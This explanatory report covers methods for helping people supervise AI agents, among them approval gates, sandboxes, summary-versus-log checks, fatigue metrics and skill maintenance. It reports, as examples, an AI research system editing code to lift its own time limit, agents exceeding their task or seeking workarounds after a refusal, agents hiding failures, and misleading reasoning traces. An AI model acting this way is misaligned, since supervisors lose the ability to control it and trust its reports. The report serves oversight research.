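An expert with good reason to check an agent's work can still be badly informed. When the billing manager approves a change, she may see only a confidently worded summary and an approval button. Designers and managers can change what she sees, when she sees it, and what she has to do before the agent continues.

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues collected more than 20 methods for supporting supervisors but tested none of them. Two are new proposals, and the rest come from earlier research, much of it on people who were not supervising agents. The table lists the main methods that affect what a supervisor knows about a piece of work. The paper's full list also covers training, rest and job design.

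| When it acts | Method | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Limit what the agent may do without approval | Company figures on the number of requests |
| Before | Record one's own view before seeing the AI's | Experiment on simple decisions |
| Before | Choose whether and when to see the AI's answer | The same experiment |
| During | Answer a question about what an approval assumes | Experiment on writing tasks, mixed results |
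| During | Verify explicitly before a consequential step | Recommended in earlier work |
| After | Review related changes together | Recommended in earlier work |
| After | Compare the agent's summary with its action log | Tests in which agents concealed failures |
| After | Watch for faster reviews or fewer disagreements | Research on other tools |
| After | Watch whether the supervisor seeks more evidence when stakes rise | New proposal, untested |
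| After | Watch whether the agent's style changes as the supervisor tires | New proposal, untested |

### Writing down what counts as finished

Before the billing manager hands over the job, she can write down how she will judge the result. For example, a customer who stays for a whole month should pay the full price, whatever the length of the month, and a cancellation sent twice should produce only one refund. As she writes, she may realise that she hasn't decided what to charge somebody who cancels on the first day. She can then decide this herself instead of leaving it to the agent. Afterwards, she can compare the result with a standard she set before reading the agent's summary.

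This takes time and foresight. Passi and Singh call it "anticipatory" work because the user has to predict both wrong results and wrong ways of reaching a right one. In the fruit-fly test described earlier, a reviewer would have known to check more than the final number if there had been a written requirement to average each fly's data first.

A supervisor can also ask for a method that is easy to inspect. In the same laboratory, a researcher labels a fly's leg as planted if its speed is below 20 millimetres per second and as moving if it is above. A trained classifier could also take account of the fly's posture and the neighbouring video frames, but the researcher can see the threshold as a line on a graph and check by eye whether the labels make sense. The evidence for written criteria comes mostly from examples like these, not from experiments.

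### Limits that the agent can't change

In 2024 Sakana AI introduced the AI Scientist, a system that automates research. During testing, users could limit how long each experiment ran. Passi and Singh report that when experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A limit is therefore much more useful if the agent cannot change it. Jarmak makes a similar point about an incident in which the same failure could affect both a database and its recovery data. A warning in an agent's instructions does not remove its ability to delete either one.

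A supervisor can enforce limits with a sandbox, an isolated area where an agent can work freely without touching anything outside. Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84% in its internal use. The supervisor also knows what the agent can't have done. If it had no access to the invoices, she doesn't need to check whether it altered them. But sandboxes need maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

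Limits on access don't ensure that an agent sticks to its task. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, several participants described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than they were asked. Agents also look for other ways to do something after a person refuses them permission. The billing manager should compare everything the agent changed with what she asked for, even if it broke no rule.

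Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority for one class of action at a time. A good record in one class is no evidence about another, so an agent that has edited tests well for six months hasn't shown that it can issue refunds. This gives the supervisor better evidence for each decision to trust the agent, but she has to keep a separate record for each class and wait longer for the full benefit of delegation.

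### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

Making people think before they accept the AI's answer can reduce the anchoring described earlier. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to do this, which they call cognitive forcing functions. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI suggested swaps and gave reasons, but it chose the wrong ingredient to remove in a quarter of the meals.

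In the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to make their own choice before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The table shows how well they chose the ingredient to remove and how they rated the system from 1 to 5.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
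| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "The system was complex" | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on the same meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, the forcing designs lowered accuracy from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right. The designs are therefore most useful where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

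Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between effectiveness and user satisfaction. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex than the ordinary ones, but the differences in trust and willingness to use the system could be due to chance. The correlations across participants are stronger evidence of a trade-off. People who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a firm that chooses a design by its satisfaction scores could easily choose a bad one. The benefit of forcing was also greater for people who enjoy demanding thinking.

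The participants were not experts, and each decision was small. The billing manager can't write the whole program before she sees the agent's version, but she can work out one bill. If she writes down that a customer on a 62-dollar plan who leaves after ten days in March should pay 20 dollars, she is unlikely to overlook a charge of 20.67. Mitchell and colleagues add that the firm can examine a recorded view later.

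### Later tests of forced reflection

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested questions closer to what a supervisor of agents might face. Its 214 participants reviewed AI-generated plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider how the outcome would change if a key step were different, a third had to do both, and a fourth was asked no such questions.

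Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions most effectively reduced undue reliance on the AI. It did significantly better than the question about changing a step, but not significantly better than no question. After they adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of a correct judgment were lower with the question about assumptions than with no question (odds ratio 0.45). Answering both kinds of question brought no clear benefit, and participants thought the less effective question was more helpful.

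One possible weakness is that an AI model also wrote the assumptions participants chose from. If an agent didn't account for a phone resending a cancellation, it probably won't list "each request arrives only once" among its assumptions. The billing manager could then answer every question correctly and still miss the double refund. Naming a missing assumption would be harder for her, but it would draw on her own knowledge of payments.

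Other evidence is mixed too. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing functions may have worsened automation bias, and other research in which physicians grew tired of alerts. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback about people's own thinking led them to leave less to an AI assistant while practising fractions. That may help them learn, but catching errors in finished work is a different task. Forced reflection seems worth trying on a few important decisions, but little evidence supports attaching a question to every approval.

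### Approval requests and fatigue

An agent may stop during its work to ask whether it can run a command or change a file. In principle, this informs the supervisor of each action before it happens, but Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of these requests and became less attentive as requests piled up (the approval fatigue described earlier).

A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because a perfect supervisor would approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. A better measure is the share of dangerous requests that people approve. *Claude Code Auto Mode* (Ahmed, 2026), a blog post, reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. An automated classifier that judges whether a command is safe caught 89%. A full comparison would also count the harmless commands that each blocked. Anthropic sells the product that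 uses the classifier, and paid testers may care less than people working on their own files.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 62% of users have turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for command-line commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. Ahmed describes a list of permitted commands that grew to dozens of entries, each added by clicking "allow" without reading further.

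*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, calls permanent permission the most common remedy for approval fatigue and the worst for long-term security. Each time a user grants it, the agent can do more without asking again. Some tools use past approvals to predict what a user wants, but *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that people may have approved those actions because they were tired or under pressure to deliver.

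Approval requests often give users too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request gave them too little information (some reports must involve both). For example, a request to run a setup script can look routine even when the script contains dangerous instructions. Because the paper examined only reports of damage, it doesn't show how often approvals go wrong.

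A request for approval is more useful when it describes the action's effect. A manager can check "charge 4,120 customers a total of $83,000; this can't be undone", but she learns very little from "Run the billing update". *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user can reverse an action. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which compares the software that runs AI agents, recommends putting that software's own warning above the agent's description, because an agent can describe a dangerous command calmly. It also recommends exposing hidden characters that could disguise a command, and letting people refuse requests from a locked phone but not approve them.

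### Why asking less often can inform more

Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a day, two of them dangerous, and the manager has an hour to answer them all, or 18 seconds for each. If limits set in advance remove 84% of the requests, all of them harmless, she has 32 left and nearly two minutes for each. One in 16 is now dangerous instead of one in 100, so she also has more reason to read them carefully.

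A filter can make mistakes and still help. Suppose it wrongly lets 10% of dangerous actions through without asking the supervisor. If she used to catch 13.6% of dangerous requests, as the paid testers did, she now has to catch just over 15% of those she still sees to stop as many as before. If fewer interruptions raise her catch rate above that, the firm catches more dangerous actions by asking her less often.

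This arithmetic doesn't show that her attention will improve, because she might spend the time she saves on other work. Anthropic's 84% measures the drop in requests in its internal use, not how well people handled the remaining ones. A filter also makes it harder for her to notice a pattern across small actions that seem harmless individually.

The survey of approval designs found that only one approach, asking more when the risk is higher, is claimed to both reduce fatigue and provide strong security, but no product used it. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier screens the agent's actions, is at least similar. Anthropic says that research by its own staff and several outside groups suggests auto mode is safer than how a typical user handles permission requests. That leaves the supervisor to decide where the limits should be and find out what the classifier misses.

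### Gates before irreversible steps

Some actions should have a separate check even if the agent has permission for everything that leads up to them. The billing agent can edit and test a draft without interruption, but before it sends invoices, the manager should see how many customers are affected, the total amount, and the largest change from the previous month. Customers will get their invoices later if she is in a meeting when the draft is ready.

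Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review from an effective gate. After an advisory review, the agent can still carry out a change even if the record shows that the supervisor rejected it. An effective gate connects her decision to the system that performs the action, so her rejection stops it. She can test the gate by rejecting a harmless trial change and confirming that it never reaches customers. The test doesn't show whether she will make the right decision.

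*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends withdrawing every open approval request when a supervisor stops an agent midway. Otherwise, the supervisor might stop the agent in the afternoon, then find an old request on her phone that evening and approve an action she thought she had prevented.

### Knowing when to interrupt

Between approvals, a supervisor can watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic's study of autonomy found that experienced users of Claude Code do this more often than beginners. But a supervisor has to know when to interrupt. Passi and Singh argue that companies have focused on pause buttons and confirmation requests partly because these are easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

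They recommend monitoring that is "actionable, not exhaustive". Many interfaces show whatever the system can easily supply, such as a scrolling list of the tools an agent has used. A supervisor reading this list could easily miss that the agent has kept a false result from one of those tools. The billing manager would do better to watch the number of refunds per hour and decide in advance to stop the agent if that number doubles.

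She learns little else from this signal, and many errors won't affect it. Even if refunds never double, she may be charging everyone 67 cents too much. Passi and Singh support this approach with fieldwork and a review of other research, which do not show how many more errors people catch when they use it.

### Reviewing related changes together

After the agent finishes a unit of work, it can present all the related changes for review at once, usually as a *diff*, which marks what it added and removed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because people can then judge how the changes fit together. Suppose a change in one file makes the app resend a cancellation if it gets no reply, and a change in another issues a refund for every cancellation received. Each change looks sensible when reviewed separately, but a reviewer who reads them together is more likely to notice that the app could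 refund a customer twice.

The disadvantage of grouping is that the supervisor learns of a mistake only after the agent has built on it. Grouping therefore suits work that she can easily undo, with a required approval before anything irreversible. The groups also have to be small enough to read, because 15,000 changed lines are no easier to understand on one screen. The survey of approval designs considers diffs and plans the most informative things to show users, but finds that the most common approval requests rarely include them.

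### When explanations raise trust but not accuracy

A supervisor who lacks time to examine the changes may ask the agent to explain them. An explanation can help her find a mistake only if she compares it with the work, which takes effort. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people usually form a general impression of an AI's competence instead of evaluating each explanation. They cite research in which the mere presence of an explanation increased trust and overreliance.

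Their own experiment shows how easily people miss the evidence in an explanation. When the simulated AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so people could have found the missing one by comparing the list with the photograph. Yet people who immediately saw the AI's suggestion chose correctly on only 8% of these meals. Everyone who received the AI's advice could also see its explanation, so the experiment can't show how they would have done with the advice alone.

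A convincing explanation should increase trust only if right answers get convincing explanations more often than wrong ones do. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time. It explains 95% of its right answers convincingly, but also 90% of its wrong ones. When the manager reads a convincing explanation, the chance that the answer is right is

*(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 90.5%*

The supervisor has learned almost nothing from the explanation. If only 20% of wrong answers had convincing explanations, the chance that a convincingly explained answer is right would rise to about 98%. Supervisors can make explanations more informative by asking for something that is hard to produce for a wrong answer. For example, a worked bill for a customer who cancels in March is better than a paragraph on how carefully the agent handled dates.

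The same applies to *reasoning traces*, the text in which a model sets out its steps. This text may not reflect what led the agent to act. Passi and Singh call it unstable evidence because it can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect, and it gets longer as the work gets more complex. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise found that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier. A reasoning trace may still help a supervisor decide where to look, but the supervisor should not treat it as proof of what happened.

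### Comparing the summary with the log

Because an agent's log is more reliable than its own account, Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking its summaries against the log for discrepancies. If the billing agent reports that all the tests passed, the log should show which tests ran and what they returned. Jarmak adds that each result should identify the version of the program it applies to. Otherwise, an agent could pass the tests, change another line, and truthfully report that the tests passed, even though the new version was never tested.

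Software can do some of this matching, which saves the supervisor from reading the whole log. She learns whether the reported actions took place, but not whether they were the right ones. For example, a log could show that the agent ran every test and that no test sent the same cancellation twice. The log also may not show why the agent chose one approach over another, and Passi and Singh found that the relevant records are often scattered among plans, tool results and the agent's memory.

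A firm can also test whether an agent reports failures honestly. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving it an impossible task, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file, and checking whether it reports that it can't complete the task. The test takes little effort and has a clear right answer. But an agent that reports a missing file may still conceal a failed calculation, so the firm would need several kinds of impossible task.

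### Signs that a supervisor has stopped looking

The firm can also look for signs of trouble in the supervisor's behaviour. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and whether people disagree with the agent less often as they tire. Their two further proposals, both untested, are to track whether a supervisor asks for more evidence when more is at stake, and whether the agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as she tires.

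Each of these signs has more than one explanation. A supervisor may be reviewing faster because she knows the program better, and may disagree with the agent less because it has improved. Planted errors would help to tell these explanations apart, because they directly test whether she still catches mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure. If a firm rewards long reviews, for example, supervisors can leave the file open without reading it.

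### What a sample can reveal

A supervisor who has too much work to check in full can examine a random sample. This suits what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, in which people look at results over a longer period and redesign or retrain the system to prevent future harm. A sample can show that a billing program has a problem, but most of the wrong invoices will be outside the sample.

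Suppose a share *p* of items contain a fault, and the reviewer notices a share *d* of the faults she sees. If the faults are independent, the chance that she finds at least one in *n* random checks is

*1 − (1 − p·d)^n*

If 1% of items are faulty (*p* = 0.01) and the reviewer recognizes every fault they check (*d* = 1), fifty checks have a 39.5% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of finding at least one fault. The table shows how this chance changes with the fault rate and the reviewer's skill.

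| Items with a fault | Faults the reviewer notices | Chance that 50 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | 99.5% | About 30 |
| 1% | All | 39.5% | About 300 |
| 1% | Half | 22.2% | About 600 |
| 0.1% | All | 4.9% | About 3,000 |
| 0.1% | Half | 2.5% | About 6,000 |

When faults are rare, a reviewer needs about 3/(*p·d*) checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one, where *p* is the fault rate and *d* is the chance that she spots a fault when she checks a faulty item. If she loses half her ability to spot faults, she therefore needs twice as many checks for the same chance. Even if a perfect reviewer checks 50 items and finds no faults, the true fault rate could still be more than 5%.

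A supervisor can learn more from the same number of checks if she knows where faults are likely. If 8% of refunds to customers on discounted plans are wrong, 50 checks of those refunds that miss no errors have about a 98% chance of finding at least one wrong refund. But she learns nothing about other refunds this way, so she should also check some refunds at random in case the agent fails somewhere she didn't expect.

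A random sample is also a poor way to measure how well a reviewer or an automated checker detects defects. Jarmak gives an example in which 20 of 1,000 items are defective, so a random sample of 100 contains about two. Missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 known defects in the sample, one miss changes it by only 2.5 points. The firm then has to reweight the results to estimate how common defects are in ordinary work.

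The formula assumes that faults occur independently, but mistakes in software often share a cause. The billing program divides by 30 every month. If the manager samples only cancellations from June, she could check thousands without finding the error, because June has 30 days. In March, every customer who cancels partway through the month pays the wrong amount, so one careful check would reveal it.

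## How can an organisation keep people able to judge the work?

Someone checking carefully in March will find the billing error only if they know what the customer should have paid. Airlines and nuclear power stations faced this problem long before software firms did. Their regulators require even experienced people to have practised recently, and anyone who hasn't practised enough must do so under supervision before returning to duty.

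### Minimum practice in control rooms and cockpits

The American rule for reactor operators is in *Conditions of licenses*, and the one for airline pilots is in *Pilot qualification*. Both are in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

| | Reactor operators | Airline pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter | Three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within 90 days |
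| Return after a lapse | 40 hours of shift work under another operator's direction | Three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot |
| Who certifies the return | A representative of the plant | The check pilot |

The operators' minimum comes to 56 or 60 hours a quarter, a little over a tenth of a full-time job. Neither rule ties its numbers to a measured level of skill.

Returning to duty takes more than completing a set number of hours or takeoffs. A reactor operator's 40 hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all the procedures for handing over a shift. She learns the current state of the plant while practising her skills, which helps with the out-of-the-loop problem. A returning pilot must handle a simulated failure of the most critical engine during one takeoff, and the check pilot can require further manoeuvres before certifying her.

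Practice doesn't guarantee skill, so reactor operators also take an operating test every year and rehearse specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary (Gan and Gan). The pilots' rule lets a pilot make her three takeoffs and landings and leave nearly all the flying in between to the autopilot, and this gap matters more for supervisors of AI.

### Manual flying that nobody counted

In *Manual Flight Operations* (January 2013), the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, told them that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors. It encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand in training and, when the workload was low, on ordinary flights.

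*Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), a later audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA couldn't tell how often pilots flew by hand and hadn't checked whether its advice had made any difference. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but had no industry-wide analysis to confirm this. Of nine randomly selected airlines, only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of the airlines that discouraged manual flying allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, where its managers said their pilots rarely or never flew.

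Formal evaluations didn't necessarily reveal how well pilots flew by hand either. One pilot who conducted them for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid making mistakes. The pilots' own accounts were not much help. In a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, cited by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 80% said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, but the group's average scores on manual manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, below the FAA's standard of 4. A software firm that encourages its staff to work without AI, but keeps no record of whether they do, could also misjudge how well they work without it.

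The auditors also looked at how airlines taught pilots to monitor the aircraft and its automation, which is closer to what a supervisor of agents does. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans they reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they didn't know how to assess monitoring beyond listening to what pilots called out. According to the audit, an examiner could check whether a pilot notices a changed autopilot setting or a departure from the flight path. A firm could test its supervisors in much the same way by planting errors in the work they review.

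The FAA has since given more detailed advice in *Flightpath Management* (2022), which encourages pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, and potentially entire flights. But it advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them, because the captain should be free to consider the weather, traffic and crew's experience. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, is more cautious. It supports manual practice but asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots should do it on commercial flights and to monitor whether they fly less precisely as a result.

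The two regulators disagree about how much risk to accept today to keep pilots capable of handling an emergency later. The billing manager has an easier choice, because she can write a change by hand and have the agent test it before it affects any customer. Her firm can also record how much of this practice she does, and it need not set a quota.

### The intelligent customer

British nuclear regulators expect an operator that hires contractors to remain an "intelligent customer". LexisNexis' *Intelligent Customer meaning* describes this as the in-house ability to be an informed buyer, specifier and controller of work that could affect nuclear safety. The term comes from regulatory guidance, such as the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), and is not defined in statute. A power station can pay another company to design a cooling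 system, but it needs its own people who can say what the system must do and judge whether the design is safe.

The ability to judge the work is part of what the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) calls core safety capability, the knowledge, experience and resources an operator should keep within its organisation to control nuclear safety at all times. Contractors who work inside the organisation can count towards this capability, as well as employees. When an operator relies on outside designers, ONR says its own design authority, the group responsible for understanding the plant's design, should also act as an intelligent customer for their work.

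A firm that delegates its billing program to an AI agent is in a similar position to a power station operator that hires a contractor. It needs someone who can specify that a repeated cancellation must not produce a second refund, and who can tell whether the program meets that requirement. The firm may need such a person even more than the power station needs its experts, because a good contractor's own engineers check the work before delivering it, while the firm's manager may be the only person who checks the agent's work.

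Human Factors 101's *The “Intelligent Customer”* warns that an organisation without this capability may be unable to understand its own safety case, the documented argument that its operations are safe. It cites the case of the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. One caught fire in flight over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. The Ministry of Defence had paid the manufacturer, BAE Systems, to prepare the aircraft's safety case. In 2009 an official inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved and that the ministry's team had approved the work anyway. He concluded that the ministry had failed to act as an intelligent customer and had relied too much on contractors to think about safety for it.

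Haddon-Cave blamed years of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry as well as outsourcing. Only someone who knew the aircraft well could have seen that the safety case had misjudged a fire risk, but anyone who read it carefully could have seen that many hazards were still open. An organisation needs to keep its experts and also give them time to read what they approve.

### Testing people without the AI

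A firm can employ people with the right job titles and still not know whether they would catch an error. Gan and Gan propose testing reviewers' unaided detection. A reviewer judges cases she hasn't seen before, without the AI or automated checker she normally uses. Some of the cases contain a fault, and someone else has already established which ones. If real errors are too rare, the firm can plant them. It must also count the correct cases she rejects, since otherwise she could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Her score is *d′*, the measure of sensitivity introduced earlier, which accounts for both the faults she catches and the correct cases she rejects.

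The cases should resemble those she would face if the AI were unavailable. If the billing company's checker is most likely to fail when the company adds a new payment provider, a test on last year's invoices would be too easy. The company should also record how long she takes, because she would need to find the fault before the invoices go out.

A useful test needs many cases. The earlier reviewer, who catches half of the faults and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct cases, has a *d′* of 1.645. If she was tested on 100 faulty and 100 correct cases, the standard error of this figure is about 0.25. The 95% interval runs from about 1.15 to 2.14, so at the same false-alarm rate she might really catch anywhere from 31% to 69% of faults. Adding 300 correct cases would reduce the standard error to 0.16, while adding 300 faulty ones instead would reduce it only to about 0.22. This is because she rejects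 so few correct cases that her false-alarm rate is harder to measure than the share of faults she catches.

A test of this size can distinguish her from someone who catches 90% of faults, but it can't detect a small loss of skill. If she took the test twice, her detection rate would have to fall from 50% to about 24% before the difference was clearly more than chance. If ten reviewers took it twice and all lost skill at a similar rate, a fall from 50% to about 41% would be enough. But 200 cases take one person 33 hours at ten minutes each. A firm could spread out the testing by switching off the AI for a few randomly chosen cases each week, though a result would then take months.

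Chance also makes skill seem to fade faster than it does, because people who did well partly by luck tend to score lower next time. Gan and Gan suggest correcting for this by scoring two halves of each test separately and using one half to adjust for random error in the other.

The firm should repeat the test with the AI switched on and also score the AI alone on the same cases. The table uses figures from Gan and Gan's illustration, with the false alarm rate held at 5%.

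| Who checks | Faults caught | *d′* |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer alone | 50% | 1.65 |
| The AI alone | 80% | 2.50 |
| Both, if they use independent evidence fully | 91% | 2.99 |

If the reviewer and the AI together catch only 82% of the faults, she is adding almost nothing to what the AI would catch alone. She may be deferring to it, or the two may notice the same faults. The firm can investigate by asking her to record her verdict before she sees the AI's. The way the AI reports may also cause part of the shortfall, since a pass or fail gives her less information than a score.

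The firm can also discover unnoticed failures by testing the AI again on recent work. An AI that has become worse at finding faults may still produce confident reports every day. The same kind of test could help decide how many agents one person should supervise. Tomašev and colleagues consider it crucial to know how many a person can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. A firm could plant errors in the agents' work, give a supervisor more agents, and see when she starts to miss the errors.

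### Working without AI, and taking turns

A firm that finds its reviewers' skills are slipping could have them do some of the work without AI. The evidence that recent practice predicts pilots' manual skill supports this, but in the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI after the tool arrived, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If they lost skill, regular work without AI was not enough to prevent it. If they only became less attentive, a firm would also have to make sure people concentrate when they work without AI.

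There may also be too little work to keep everyone in practice. Suppose the billing company makes 200 changes to its program each month and reserves 20 for people to write by hand. Ten programmers would get two each. If a programmer needs six a month to stay capable, the company has to choose between giving three people enough practice and giving all ten too little.

An organisation might try rotation, in which people take turns doing the work by hand. Gan and Gan describe rotation as an established response to automation, but give no figures on how well it works. Its value depends on how quickly people lose skill between turns. In Gan and Gan's example of a skill reserve, people lose 10% of their skill in each period. If that period is a month and three people take turns, each has two months off and returns with 81% of the skill they had when they stopped. If ten people take turns, each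 has nine months off and returns with 39%. A large rotation can therefore give every employee some experience of the work without keeping any of them ready to take over.

### Can simulation replace routine work?

Medicine has the most encouraging evidence. McGaghie and colleagues (2011), whom Gan and Gan cite, compared studies of medical training and found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical education. In deliberate practice, people work repeatedly on a defined weakness and get feedback. But this result for specific skills doesn't show that simulated cases can replace the variety of cases a professional sees in years of ordinary work.

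Pilots can do all three of their required landings in an approved simulator. Relief pilots on international flights routinely do this, according to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*. Regulators evidently accept simulation in place of some kinds of practice, and landing is a well-defined task that a simulator can reproduce closely.

Simulation seems to prepare pilots less well for surprises. The 2016 audit describes a 2013 NASA study that gave pilots abnormal events, some in the predictable, scripted form common in airline training and others less predictable, as on a real flight. The researchers concluded that what pilots learn in training may not carry over well to real emergencies. The FAA similarly warns that pilots know many of the standard manual exercises so well that the exercises may not measure their underlying skill. It suggests adding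 unexpected situations or less familiar tasks, such as flying a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out without the usual guidance.

The billing company could build exercises from its old incidents. It could give a programmer the version of the program that issued double refunds and ask her to find out why some customers received too much. She would practise on a fault she might not meet in years of ordinary work. But if every exercise contains a double refund, she will learn to look for double refunds. She also starts each exercise knowing that something is wrong, whereas at work she has to notice that first. Some exercises should therefore contain no fault.

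Simulation can probably replace some routine practice, especially for rare faults and for skills the firm can define precisely. To check whether it has worked, the firm has to test people on new cases afterwards rather than rely on the number of hours they trained.

### Giving people work so that they learn

Managers usually give a task to whoever can do it best or most cheaply, and that will increasingly be an AI agent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest sometimes giving people tasks that AI could do more efficiently, so that they keep their skills. For junior staff, they suggest choosing tasks at the edge of what each person can do.

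Writing changes takes people longer than reviewing the agent's. If the billing company has people write ten changes a month at six hours each, instead of reviewing them at an hour each, it spends an extra 50 hours. People can learn more in those hours if the company chooses the tasks carefully. A junior programmer will learn much more about payments from working out what happens when a phone sends the same cancellation twice than from changing the colour of a button. The agent can then review her code, which gives her the feedback that Bainbridge considered necessary for this kind of knowledge. She should finish her own attempt first, since otherwise she may only learn to accept the agent's corrections.

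Tomašev and colleagues propose this but have not tested it. The experiments on programmers and pupils described earlier make it plausible, because people learned more when they had to work through problems themselves. Nobody has shown how many such tasks a professional needs, or how long the benefit lasts. The junior programmer's manager also has to excuse her from the usual targets while she does these tasks. Otherwise, like the employee in Cotton's example, she will have good reason to give them to the agent.

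### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will require some organisations to use competent supervisors, but it sets no minimum amount of practice like the shifts required of reactor operators. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes understanding the systems' limits, staying aware of automation bias and being able to override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

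Neither duty applies yet. The rules for most high-risk uses were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An agent that edits a billing program probably falls into neither group, so the manager's employer would have no such duty towards her.

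Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how supervisors should maintain their competence when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they could manage while part of the system was unavailable. It also leaves the organisation to decide what competence is "necessary". Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over when an AI fails, finding its errors, and working with it well enough that the two do better together than either would alone. A supervisor might be able to do the first but not the others.

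The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion article, argues that the law can guarantee people the chance to intervene but not the ability to tell when they should. It calls for regular practice without AI and for rules requiring supervisors to demonstrate that they can override a system. The demonstration would have to test supervisors' judgment as well as their use of the controls.

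An organisation could fill these gaps by adapting the reactor rules, as Gan and Gan suggest. It would set a minimum amount of unaided checking, periodically test people on cases with known answers, and have anyone who fell below the minimum return under supervision. Gan and Gan would base the minimum on the share of errors people must be able to catch, rather than on hours. Since nobody yet knows how much practice people need to reach a given detection rate in most office work, a firm would have to start with a guess and adjust it as test results came in.

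## When can human expertise be allowed to lapse?

Minimum practice, unaided tests and simulation all take working time, and a firm that kept up every skill its staff once had would have little time left for other work. It therefore has to choose which skills to maintain and which to let lapse. The billing company's programmers, for example, no longer practise long division, and although a calculator could break, no customer is worse off.

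### The case for letting skills go

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, argues that most deskilling is harmless in the long run. Sailors who adopted the sextant stopped reading the night sky in detail, and satellite navigation later made the sextant unnecessary. Early drivers had to set their engine's ignition timing by ear, but modern engines are so reliable that their owners never learn how. Each time, individuals lost a skill while the work as a whole got better. Appiah takes a similar view of colonoscopy, citing pooled data from 24,000 patients in which AI raised detection rates by about 20%. He argues that patients benefit even if each doctor becomes slightly less sharp.

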